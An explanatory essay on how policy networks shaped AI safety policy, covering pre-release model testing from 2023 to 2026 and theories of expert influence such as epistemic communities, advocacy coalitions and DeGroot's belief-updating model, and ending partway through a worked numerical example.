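# Policy networks and the making of AI safety policy

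## What a policy network is, and who belongs to those around AI safety

A policy network is a set of people and organisations with lasting ties through advice, money, jobs or joint work in one area of policy. Political scientists use the term because new rules often start well outside the ministry that issues them. Someone works out an idea and colleagues and acquaintances take it up, so a few dozen people may have been arguing about it for years before a minister announces it. Much of AI safety policy, meaning the rules and practices meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, has developed in roughly this way.

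One such idea is that governments should test AI models before companies release them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and fairly complete case for testing before release. It proposes that developers check their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or help with weapons, and separately for a tendency to use them harmfully. Outsiders would do some of the checking, and regulation might set a minimum period for it. Of the paper's 21 authors, 13 worked at AI companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (10 at Google DeepMind, 2 at OpenAI and 1 at Anthropic). The others came from universities, think tanks and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had begun testing models from outside.

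Putting any of this into practice required company managers to agree to hand over unreleased models, ministers to pay for an office able to examine them, and engineers to write the tests. Some of that happened quickly. In November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives of the main AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The chair's statement records their view that models should be tested both before and after deployment (UK Government, *Safety Testing*, 2023), and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to run the tests. Two of the paper's 21 authors then went into government. In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American counterpart, to design and run tests (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Jade Leung, who was at OpenAI when the paper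 came out, became chief technology officer of the British institute and, in August 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025).

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that by early 2026 outside tests had become part of companies' risk assessments before deployment. None of this proves that the 2023 paper persuaded anyone. Few people at the time knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a government that wanted testers for its own reasons would have turned to the same small group.

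### Ties and policy ideas

A tie is a lasting link that carries something, such as advice, contacts, joint work or money. Leung's post as adviser is a tie of advice. Christiano moved from OpenAI to the non-profit to government, and people usually stay in touch with former colleagues. Scale AI, a data company, worked with the US testing office to build DualChem, a set of 600 questions that measures how far models help with chemistry that could serve good or bad ends. FedScoop described it in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These will presumably be ties of money, with each company paying the auditor that checks its models.

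Two actors can have several ties at once, and the ties need not be mutual. A single briefing is only a contact, though it may be a sign of a longer relationship.

A policy idea is a claim about what governments or companies ought to do, with a reason attached, in a form that people can pass on. Ideas change as people pass them on. When Shevlane and colleagues (2023) argued for testing models before release, they had in mind harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is about hacking, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It keeps the idea of testing before release but leaves out much of what Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test for.

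Writers on AI also use the word "network" when recommending how to arrange institutions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that a "network of networks", made up of overlapping bodies such as the G7, UN panels and standards organisations, suits AI better than one central agency would. The term "policy network" only describes who has ties with whom, and the arrangement may work badly.

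### What counts as safe is itself in dispute

People in these networks disagree about what they are protecting. Some want to ensure humanity's survival, or at least avoid catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues belong to this group, and they openly left out harms that arise from AI's interaction with wider social and economic forces, as well as harms from models that do important jobs badly.

Others put present harms first, such as discrimination, privacy intrusions and false content. In November 2026 Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press, for its story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the US administration was treating model safety as a national security matter and putting that ahead of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US office's mission statement,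 supports Toh's point about emphasis. It limits the office's security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.

Others see regulation as the main danger. When the Commerce Department reorganised its testing office in 2025, it said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In 2026 President Trump opened an order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President), by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

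Testing before release can win support from people in several of these camps, but they have different reasons for wanting it and want different tests. Testing a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, does not help someone worried about biased hiring software. Whether a network has made AI policy "safer" therefore depends on whose measure of safety is used.

### The actors

AI companies build the models, know the most about them, and mostly decide who sees them before release. They also lobby. Government AI offices test, study or regulate advanced AI: the UK AI Security Institute (the Bletchley institute, renamed), the EU AI Office, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models or review safety claims from outside both industry and government. Their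 position is awkward because, as the Associated Press noted, the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

Think tanks turn research into proposals that officials can use. GovAI, which began at Oxford and which Leung helped to found, according to its profile *Jade Leung*, appears repeatedly in this history. The Federation of American Scientists, another think tank, called for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Philanthropic funders pay for many of the think tanks and evaluators. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Campaigners range from the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, to civil rights groups such as Upturn, and their goals often differ. Academics contribute research and standing.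 Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, was among the 21 authors.

The networks around AI safety have no formal membership. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes a community united by shared concerns, with members from computer science, law and philosophy. Many of them arrived through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that came to rank AI among the gravest threats. Studying policy and pushing for it are also hard to separate. *Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field, includes both in its definition of the subject: "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems".

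### Measuring a position in a network

Researchers who map such networks draw each actor as a point (a node) and each tie as a line. Four nodes are enough to show the main measures. Suppose a company, an evaluator and a government AI office all have ties with each other, while a think tank has a tie only with the office.

An actor's degree is its number of ties, so the office has degree 3. An actor's clustering is the share of pairs among its contacts that have a tie to each other. An actor with *k* contacts has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of contacts, so the office's three contacts make three pairs. Only one of those pairs, the company and the evaluator, has a tie, so the office's clustering is 1/3.

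A broker is an actor that links others who would otherwise have no contact. One way to measure an actor's brokerage is to count the pairs of other actors whose shortest path to each other runs through it. The office lies on the shortest path for two of the three pairs of other actors, because the think tank can reach the company and the evaluator only through the office, while those two can talk directly.

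| Actor | Degree | Clustering | Other pairs whose shortest path runs through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Evaluator | 2 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Government AI office | 3 | 1/3 | 2 of 3 |
| Think tank | 1 | undefined | 0 of 3 |

If the office closes, the think tank loses all its contacts in the network, while the company and the evaluator lose little. As long as the office stays open, its staff can decide which of the think tank's ideas the other two hear about.

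Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with others who are like them or think like them. Suppose the heads of the company, the evaluator and the office all trained on the same fellowship, and the head of the think tank did not. All three pairs of former fellows have a tie, but only one of the three mixed pairs does. Homophily would produce that pattern, but so would other histories. When the shared trait is an opinion, people may have come to agree because they worked together, and a map drawn at a single date cannot show whether the agreement or the tie came first.

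The numbers also depend on whom the researcher includes, and funders are easy to leave out. If the researcher adds a funder that supports both the think tank and the evaluator, those two have a second route to each other that is just as short and bypasses the office.

### From 2015 to December 2026

The groups existed for years before governments paid much attention. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss long-term risks from AI, and OpenAI launched as a non-profit that December. GovAI formed at Oxford in 2018, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ministers began to ask questions that people in these groups had already drafted answers to.

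Most of the instruments now in use date from the next two years. In July 2023 leading companies gave the White House voluntary promises that included testing models before release. In September Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a company's own rule tying levels of model capability to required safeguards. President Biden's order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act, in force from August 2024, both included a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States announced an international network of safety institutes. The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A month later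 California's governor vetoed a state safety bill, SB 1047.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. In June the US institute became CAISI, assigned to serve as industry's main point of contact in government, according to NIST (2025). California passed a narrower transparency law, SB 53, in September.

The American position then changed again. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because it was good at hacking. Within weeks the White House was discussing a review of new models before release, reportedly based on the British system; The Decoder summarised the reports in *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. On 5 May CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some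 of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The next day Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the plan to the approval of new drugs, as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The measures that followed were milder than drug approval. President Trump pulled one version of the order amid worries about US competitiveness, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 2 June he signed another, Executive Order 14409, which lets developers choose whether to give the government early access. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News found in *White House framework for testing AI models remains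 hidden* (2026). Later in September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord. On 10 November two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require reviews before release and give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine each model, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to dates for its main promises, including hiring auditors. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

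### Three readings of the same history

People explain this record in three ways. Some think the groups persuade officials through expertise, because officials do not understand the technology and listen to those who do. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging what is true, and a policy aim. Others think the members agreed with each other before the evidence came in, philanthropists paid for their posts, and their ideas won because they were organised. Political scientists call such an alliance an advocacy coalition. Still others suspect that the groups serve the companies they have ties with, knowingly or not, and that the result is regulatory capture, in which policy favours an industry's interests over the public's.

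A tie alone is not enough to show which of these accounts is right. Christiano's move into government fits all of them, because the department could be described as having hired a leading expert, a believer, or a former OpenAI manager.

The evidence would favour knowledge as the explanation if officials changed their minds in the direction of new evidence, especially officials who began with other values and had no links to the group, and if the experts dropped their own ideas when those failed. Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, when an administration that had scorned safety rules began to consider reviews once it was clear what a model could do to computer networks. But this administration already cared about hacking, so its change of mind was perhaps small.

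The case that conviction and money explain a policy network's influence would be stronger if its members held their views before the evidence appeared and did not revise them in response to it, if adoption of its ideas followed shared funders and former colleagues more closely than expertise, and if those ideas faded when sympathetic officials left.

The view that company interest shapes policy would gain support if rules kept softening where they burdened companies most, if proposals with wide expert backing failed whenever companies opposed them, or if evaluators became more lenient as they came to depend on company access. The 2026 order offers a small test. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners,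 that some industry officials wanted 14, and that the signed order gives 30. That is much closer to what those industry officials wanted. But the partners are supposed to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure, and a shorter wait gets the model to them sooner, so a public-spirited official might also have wanted one. Telling these motives apart would require knowing who asked for what, and whether the officials had already made up their minds.

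## Theories of how expert groups shape policy

Political scientists were trying to distinguish the motives of expert groups long before anyone tested an AI model. Their theories disagree about what holds a group of experts and officials together: familiarity with an issue, a shared account of cause and effect, deep conviction, a shared way of talking, or attachment to a particular policy tool. What holds the group together affects what it will do when its allies leave office or when it turns out to be wrong.

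### Issue networks

In the 1970s, most accounts of Washington described an "iron triangle" of a government bureau, the congressional committee that oversaw it and the interest group it served, which helped each other and kept outsiders away. In *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, Heclo (1978) called this picture "disastrously incomplete". The federal government had taken on subjects such as energy, health costs and welfare, where nobody was sure what would work, and officials needed people who knew the arguments. An issue network grew around each subject, made up of a loose and changing set of officials, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and activists who knew each other through the issue.

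People join an issue network by reading, talking and arguing about the subject until others feel they have to answer them. A relevant degree helps but isn't essential. Members share a vocabulary and a sense of what the main disputes are, but may agree on nothing else. In one of Heclo's examples, experts close to the conservation movement drafted President Carter's energy plan. The administration amended it at the last minute when it became clear that the planners had largely bypassed people concerned with the wider economy. Once the plan reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs joined in, and no one could turn so many knowledgeable people into a coalition.

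Heclo expected replacing top officials to make little difference. A president can dismiss an appointee, but the replacement will probably come from the same network, because its members decide who counts as qualified. Only three members of Carter's cabinet were his own people. One had to resign after six months, and the other two soon came under pressure to leave.

The theory would be hard to defend if a small, fixed group controlled a modern policy area for years, or if a president filled the posts with outsiders and got lasting changes from them. Heclo explains well why arguments among experts never end. Members earn their reputations by challenging accepted wisdom, and nobody gets much credit for closing a debate. But he doesn't explain why one proposal becomes law and another doesn't, which is a more basic limitation of the theory.

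### Epistemic communities

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, Haas (1992) argued that governments turn to certain expert groups, which he called epistemic communities, when they don't know what to do. Members of such a group share values, beliefs about causes, ways of judging claims, and a policy goal. The campaign to protect the ozone layer, one of the cases in that issue, shows all four. Members wanted to protect people from harmful radiation, and they believed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. They agreed on how to judge claims about the atmosphere, and they worked to get governments to restrict the gases.

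A group with only some of these traits is not an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but not political aims, while Keynesian economists might form an epistemic community. In Haas's scheme, members of an interest group share aims but not an understanding of causes that they would give up if the evidence contradicted it.

These groups gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders usually have a fair idea of what they want and who will support them. But when a problem is new or very technical, and especially after a shock, they may not know which policy would serve their own interests, and the usual procedures may stop working. So they ask specialists, who interpret the problem, say what is likely to follow from each option, and sometimes persuade leaders to see the national interest differently. A few specialists then take posts in ministries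 and international secretariats, and their view of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

If Haas is right, policy should move towards the experts' causal beliefs in countries where their community is active, and later or not at all elsewhere. He proposed testing this by comparing such countries, by looking at policy before and after the experts arrived, and by asking which other plausible outcomes their advice had ruled out. He also predicted that the experts would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, which an interest group would not do. Haas cites atmospheric scientists employed by a company who stuck to their findings on ozone even though these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. Their example is a reason not to dismiss experts because of who employs them, though one case can't show how common such independence is.

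In the same article, Haas remarks that the ties among members give them moral support and also inhibit them from recanting beliefs they share with colleagues. This is a reason to doubt the prediction, because people under that pressure seem unlikely to withdraw reliably when the facts go against them.

Researchers have seldom tested the theory properly. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but few studies checked for all four features of an epistemic community. More often, writers used the term for any group of experts who give advice. Some of the research Dunlop reviews fits the theory poorly. A survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their left-right political position, so knowledge alone did not explain those preferences. In disputes over growth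 hormones for livestock, American and European experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side's interpretation helped justify its own government's policy.

### The arms control experts and the 1972 treaty

Adler (1992) tells the best-known success story in *The emergence of cooperation*. Someone recommended the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post of the same title, as an account of people much like the forum's members.

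In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. In effect, they agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. Adler traces this idea to a group of American scientists and strategists who had worked out why missile defences could be dangerous.

To illustrate their reasoning, suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The victim can still fire back 100, and fear of those 100 prevents the attack. If the attacker then gains a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it would hardly help against a first strike of 1,000, but it would stop the whole reply. Striking first becomes more tempting, and the other side has good reason to build more missiles. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had no experience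 to check such models against. Adler argues that this is how the models came to shape what leaders expected.

There is some evidence that the experts changed minds. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put the experts' argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral. Five years later his government signed the treaty. The treaty's content also fits the experts' theory closely. A general wish for better relations could have led to many other agreements, and few people would think of restricting defences unless they had heard a reason to.

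But leaders had other motives for the same choice. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, so leaders could have given them up without the experts' theory. McNamara accepted the experts' argument but still announced a limited American system later in 1967, under political pressure. President Nixon then pressed ahead with a version of it, which gave Soviet leaders a bargaining reason to want limits. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) also notes that the US government had selected the experts in the first place, so they were not simply outsiders. The comparison Haas recommends is hard to make because there was no third superpower without such experts.

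Adler's own account leaves room for these doubts, since in it politicians selected the new ideas before they spread abroad. In their conclusion to the same journal issue, translated into Spanish as *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, Adler and Haas (1992) allow that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create. Later events also support these doubts. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis, examines how a network of scientists and strategists supported American and Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s. Many of the programmes still faltered, and observers have often blamed high politics and changing national interests. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty under a president who wanted missile defences. The experts probably had more influence on what kind of treaty the superpowers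 signed than on whether they wanted one.

### When experts prevail

Cross collected the conditions under which other researchers had found experts to be persuasive. Experts are more persuasive when the problem is new or complex, when officials are unhappy with existing policy, and when the experts can reach all the top decision-makers. They do better early on, while people are still settling the terms of the debate, and on technical matters rather than questions of broad political belief. They also do better when they have respected quantitative data, when the problem concerns nature rather than society, and when their rivals are less united or less sure of their aims. They tend to prevail when their goals are compatible with the norms of the institution they are advising.

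Some of these conditions make influence harder to show. If experts succeed mainly where officials already dislike the old policy and the new one suits the institution, the experts' advice may only have given officials a respectable reason for something they were ready to do. The best evidence of persuasion would come from cases where experts succeed without those conditions.

Cross adds the hypothesis that more cohesive groups have more influence. The signs of cohesion are demanding selection and training, frequent and preferably informal meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture. Cross's own research on the European Union illustrates this. Member states' ambassadors there have instructions from home and strong incentives to bargain hard, yet they tend to look for consensus and then try to persuade their governments to accept it. Senior EU military officials who receive rigid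 instructions sometimes skip a meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions.

Cross also disagrees with Haas about uncertainty, which is nearly constant in international affairs. A crisis may lead officials to consult experts, but greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily give the experts more influence, and those whom officials listen to often already had established reputations.

The hypothesis is testable in principle. A divided group that prevailed over a united one in similar circumstances would count against it. Adler's case already fits it slightly badly, because the arms control community was really several factions with common ground against their rivals. Cohesion is also a doubtful sign of knowledge. Cross thinks strong social bonds can help members overcome substantive disagreements and so persuade outsiders. An official who hears from a confident, united group then cannot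 tell whether evidence or friendship produced the agreement.

### Advocacy coalitions

In *Policy Change and Learning* (1993), the American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith set out a framework that describes a policy area as a contest, lasting a decade or more, between advocacy coalitions. Each coalition includes researchers and other experts, along with officials, campaigners, businesses and sometimes journalists. Its members share basic beliefs about the policy and coordinate their efforts.

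Beliefs come in three layers. The deep core consists of general values, such as how to weigh freedom against equality. The policy core applies those values to a whole policy area and includes beliefs about how serious the problem is, who should have authority over it, and whether markets or the state should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets, deadlines or the exact limit in a rule.

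Evidence has the most effect on beliefs about details. A measurement can show that a filter doesn't work, but not that clean water matters more than jobs. Policy core beliefs do contain factual claims, but people examine unwelcome findings more critically than welcome ones, and data on a whole policy area can nearly always be interpreted in another way. Anyone who gives up a core belief may also lose allies. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith therefore expected a coalition to give up secondary beliefs before it admitted any weakness in its policy core. They expected the core of a government programme to survive as long as the coalition behind it held power, unless a higher level of government imposed a change. Big changes would usually need an outside shock, such as an economic crisis or an election.

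*Model or Metaphor?*, Dowding's (1995) critical review of research on policy networks, describes a study that fits these expectations rather well. Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair mapped the positions of environmental groups, oil companies and government agencies on offshore drilling over four periods. The environmentalists and the companies stayed far apart throughout, while the agencies moved between them. The departments of energy and the interior shifted towards the environmentalists under Carter, then moved back when the energy crisis came. However, positions can be a poor guide to power, and Dowding notes that the study offers little evidence of who shaped policy.

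Another British case is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 1989 a Conservative government with a reputation for harshness on crime passed the Children Act, which treated children as people with rights. A coalition of professionals had been building support for that approach for at least twenty years, according to Dowding, and publicity about child abuse helped them. The coalition succeeded even though the government's ideology favored the opposite approach, but the publicity may count as the sort of shock the theory requires.

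The theory would be wrong if coalitions regularly dissolved and re-formed from one issue to the next, or if research alone often led opponents to agree on core questions. But it allows for some learning between coalitions, mainly when they have good quantitative data and the experts on each side respect each other's professional standing.

### Discourse coalitions

People can also advance the same policy without sharing beliefs or even meeting. Maarten Hajer, a Dutch political scientist, made this argument in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), a study of acid rain in Britain and the Netherlands. His unit of analysis is the story-line, a short account that makes a complicated problem easy to talk about. One example was "acid rain", which involved chemistry, forestry, fishing and the running of power stations. Hardly anyone understood all of these, but a forester and an engineer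 could both use the phrase while having rather different things in mind. A discourse coalition consists of the people who use the same story-lines and the practices in which they use them.

For Hajer, a discourse coalition dominates only when it has succeeded in two stages. In the first, speakers have to use its new terms to be taken seriously. In the second, the terms become part of regulations, budgets and organisations' working methods. British politicians began to talk about the environment in a new way during the 1980s, but the regulation of power stations mostly continued as before.

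Apparent consensus may therefore reflect vague language. For example, supporters of AI testing who want different tests could keep working together while "safety" remained undefined, but might fall out once someone had to write the test. To refute Hajer, one would look for cases where the words made no difference, either because officials adopted the same measures whether or not the story-line had caught on, or because allies had privately agreed on substance before they shared any language. Such cases are hard to establish because people with similar beliefs usually talk alike.

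### Instrument constituencies

In *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation* (2014), Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons described a group committed to a particular policy tool. They traced the history of emissions trading, under which a government limits total pollution and lets firms buy and sell permits to pollute. Economists proposed the idea in the 1960s, and American regulators tried versions of it in the 1970s, partly so that new factories could open in areas with dirty air. Congress adopted it in 1990 for the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. The European Union applied it to carbon dioxide in 2005, although it had been wary of the idea in the climate negotiations of the 1990s.

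As the tool spread from one problem to another, it attracted economists, officials, consultants, brokers and exchange staff who knew how to design, run and study it. Voß and Simons call such a group an instrument constituency. Its members joined both because the tool seemed likely to solve a public problem and because they could gain positions from it, such as a research programme, a consulting business or a job in a new agency. They can be sincere in promoting it, since someone who has spent ten years perfecting a method will notice new uses for it.

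In this theory, a constituency already has a solution and looks for problems to apply it to, whereas a government usually meets a problem first and then searches for a solution. If the theory is right, the constituency's members will redesign the tool or find another use for it when its original purpose disappears, and they will treat bad results as a reason to improve it. The theory would look wrong if specialists readily abandoned a failing tool for a rival, or if tools spread only where the original problem existed. But a good tool would also spread to new problems, so the spread of emissions trading is weak evidence for the theory by itself. A researcher would also have to ask whether the tool's supporters had compared it fairly with the alternatives.

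### Does the network itself explain anything?

Dowding objects to much of this literature because "policy network" began as a metaphor, and a metaphor can draw attention to something without explaining it. A scholar might find that a few farm organisations and officials dominate agricultural policy, call them a closed policy community, and then say that policy is stable because the community is closed. This describes the same fact twice without explaining how the farmers kept others out. Explaining that requires looking at their money, legal rights, information and what they can offer or threaten. Dowding argues that the members' resources explain both the policy and the shape of the network.

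British health policy shows that an elected government can use its authority to bypass a professional network. For decades doctors dominated health policy, and many scholars treated them as the model of such a network. Then Margaret Thatcher's government reviewed the health service with a small team of ministers, consulted hardly anyone and announced an internal market. The health secretary told the profession that it could work out the details but could not question the framework. The case is also evidence against Heclo's expectation that leaders would depend on people inside the network, although Dowding cautions that a government that ignores the affected groups may find its policy hard to carry out.

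Knowledge had little influence in another of Dowding's examples, a dispute over sea walls on the south-east coast of England. A local committee, whose members had all suffered in the great floods of 1953, wanted the fullest protection. The ministry preferred something cheaper and refused to pay. Both sides had engineers supporting them, so expertise gave neither an advantage and money mattered more.

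Researchers who measure networks reply that if the same actors, with the same resources, are connected differently and the outcome changes, the pattern of ties has had an effect of its own. Dowding accepts this logic and grants that formal network analysis is the only approach that explains anything by properties of the network. A plausible mechanism is that where people deal with each other repeatedly and share many contacts, a cheat's reputation spreads, so trust can develop faster.

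Edward Laumann and colleagues recorded which organisations took part in a long series of American policy decisions. The overlap between any two decisions is (*ad* − *bc*)/(*ad* + *bc*), where *a* is the number of organisations active in both, *b* and *c* are the numbers active in only the first or only the second, and *d* is the number active in neither. If 30 organisations were active in both, 10 in only the first, 10 in only the second and 50 in neither, the overlap would be (1,500 − 100)/(1,500 + 100), or 0.875, meaning that largely the same organisations took part in both. A value near zero would mean that taking part in one decision was unrelated to taking part in the other.

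When the researchers added which side each organisation took, they found that alliances were very unstable. Labour policy had a clear split between left and right, but no single division separated the camps in agriculture, health or energy. This counts against theories of durable coalitions, at least in those three fields. The researchers also found that all four communication networks had a "hollow core", with no influential go-between in the middle. Dowding suspects that the government agencies everyone was trying to reach may have filled it.

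Susan Phillips studied 33 Canadian women's organisations and found that their position in the network predicted their influence much better than their budgets did. But she measured influence by asking government officials, and the organisations with central positions were often the ones that carried messages to those officials. Officials naturally gave high ratings to the people they dealt with, so the method more or less guaranteed the result. Anyone who maps the groups around AI policy could make the same mistake.

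Later work has met part of Dowding's challenge. *Information Exchange in Policy Networks* (Leifeld and Schneider, 2012) examined who exchanged information with whom in German policy on toxic chemicals. Organisations with similar preferences seemed to seek each other out, but similar preferences explained little once Leifeld and Schneider accounted for opportunities for contact, such as sitting on the same committees. Not every tie, then, can be treated as a sign of agreement. The study doesn't show that the ties changed any policy, which was Dowding's harder question.

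### Where the predictions differ

The theories make largely similar predictions in ordinary times, when a group's allies are in office and its preferred policy tool seems to work. The table compares their predictions for three more difficult situations. The last row gives Dowding's alternative, in which outcomes result from the members' bargaining resources. Several entries are inferences, especially in the final column, because most of these writers said little about tools that outlive their purpose.

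| Theory | A new government takes office | Evidence contradicts a group's belief | A tool loses its original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue networks | New appointees come from the same network | The argument continues with new studies | Activists dispute what it is for |
| Epistemic communities | Influence lasts if members hold posts and leaders still feel uncertain | Members revise their advice or withdraw it | Members stop recommending it |
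| Advocacy coalitions | Core policy can change if a rival coalition gains power | Members give up details and keep the core | Members keep it only if it still serves their core beliefs |
| Discourse coalitions | Policy lasts if the new leaders still need the story-line | Speakers reinterpret the story-line | The name survives with a new meaning |
| Instrument constituencies | Supporters present the tool as an answer to the new government's problems | Supporters redesign the tool | Supporters find it another problem |
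| Bargaining | Policy follows whoever now holds authority and money | Each side uses the evidence that helps it | It survives if powerful actors still gain from it |

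## Models of how beliefs spread through a network

Haas, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith all thought that policy changes partly because people change their minds, but none of them worked out in much detail how a belief gets from one person to another. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have built models of this. The models are far simpler than any real group of experts and officials, which makes it easier to see which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

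### Policy learning

Dunlop and Radaelli, in *Systematizing Policy Learning*, define policy learning as the updating of beliefs about policy through experience, analysis or contact with other people. The new belief need not be better than the old one. In *The lessons of policy learning*, they point out that a politician who works out how to use a policy to humiliate the opposition has also learned something.

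They distinguish four types of learning by whether people know roughly how to solve the problem and whether they already accept anyone as an authority on it. When nobody knows what to do but officials recognise a group of experts, officials learn from the experts, as in Haas's theory. For example, scientists with a credible plan and knowledge that others lacked taught United Nations officials that the Mediterranean could be saved. When nobody knows what to do and there are no accepted experts, people learn through reflection. They talk on fairly equal terms, and some change their minds about what they want.

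When the solutions are familiar but no one is in charge, people learn by bargaining, mostly about what the others will accept. Italy, for example, offered the EU institutions economic reforms in exchange for permission to exceed the limits on its budget deficit, and both sides learned how flexible the rules were. In a hierarchy, someone with recognised authority sets a rule, and the people below learn how flexible it is and what happens if they break it.

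| Type of learning | Network that favours it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From experts | A united expert group with direct ties to officials | Groupthink, or experts who teach the wrong lesson |
| Through reflection | A broad, open network where roles overlap and nobody dominates | Professionals take over, or the talk never reaches the people who decide |
| By bargaining | Repeated dealings between actors who need each other | The same side keeps losing |
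| Under hierarchy | Short chains of command with few actors able to block a decision | People learn to comply and stop looking for anything better |

The entries on networks are partly inferred, because Dunlop and Radaelli mostly describe settings rather than patterns of ties. One policy area can also contain several types of learning. For example, officials who asked in 2023 how to test a model for dangerous capabilities were learning from experts, while the 2026 argument over how long the US government should have early access to a model was closer to bargaining.

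Researchers disagree about whether people learn better in a large and varied network. *Theories on policy learning* (Moyson and Scholten, 2018) describes both positions. Some theorists of deliberation think larger networks help because they bring in more opinions. Others expect people from different backgrounds to trust each other less, and opponents to overestimate the threat from each other.

### DeGroot's model

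In 1974 the American statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of how people revise their numerical estimates of something after hearing each other's. In every round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's estimates from the round before, including their own. In symbols, *x*(*t* + 1) = *Wx*(*t*), where *x*(*t*) is the list of estimates after *t* rounds and each row of *W* holds the weights one person uses, which add up to 1.

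This example uses the same four actors as the earlier example of network measures. The evaluator (A), the company (B) and the government AI office (C) form a core, and the think tank (D) is tied only to the office. All four are estimating the chance that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and they start at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The evaluator and the company each give a weight of 1/3 to every member of the core, including themselves. The office gives 0.3 to each core member, including itself, and 0.1 to the think tank. The think tank gives half its weight to the office and half to itself.

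After one round, the evaluator is at (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6. The office is at 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

| Round | Evaluator (A) | Company (B) | Office (C) | Think tank (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
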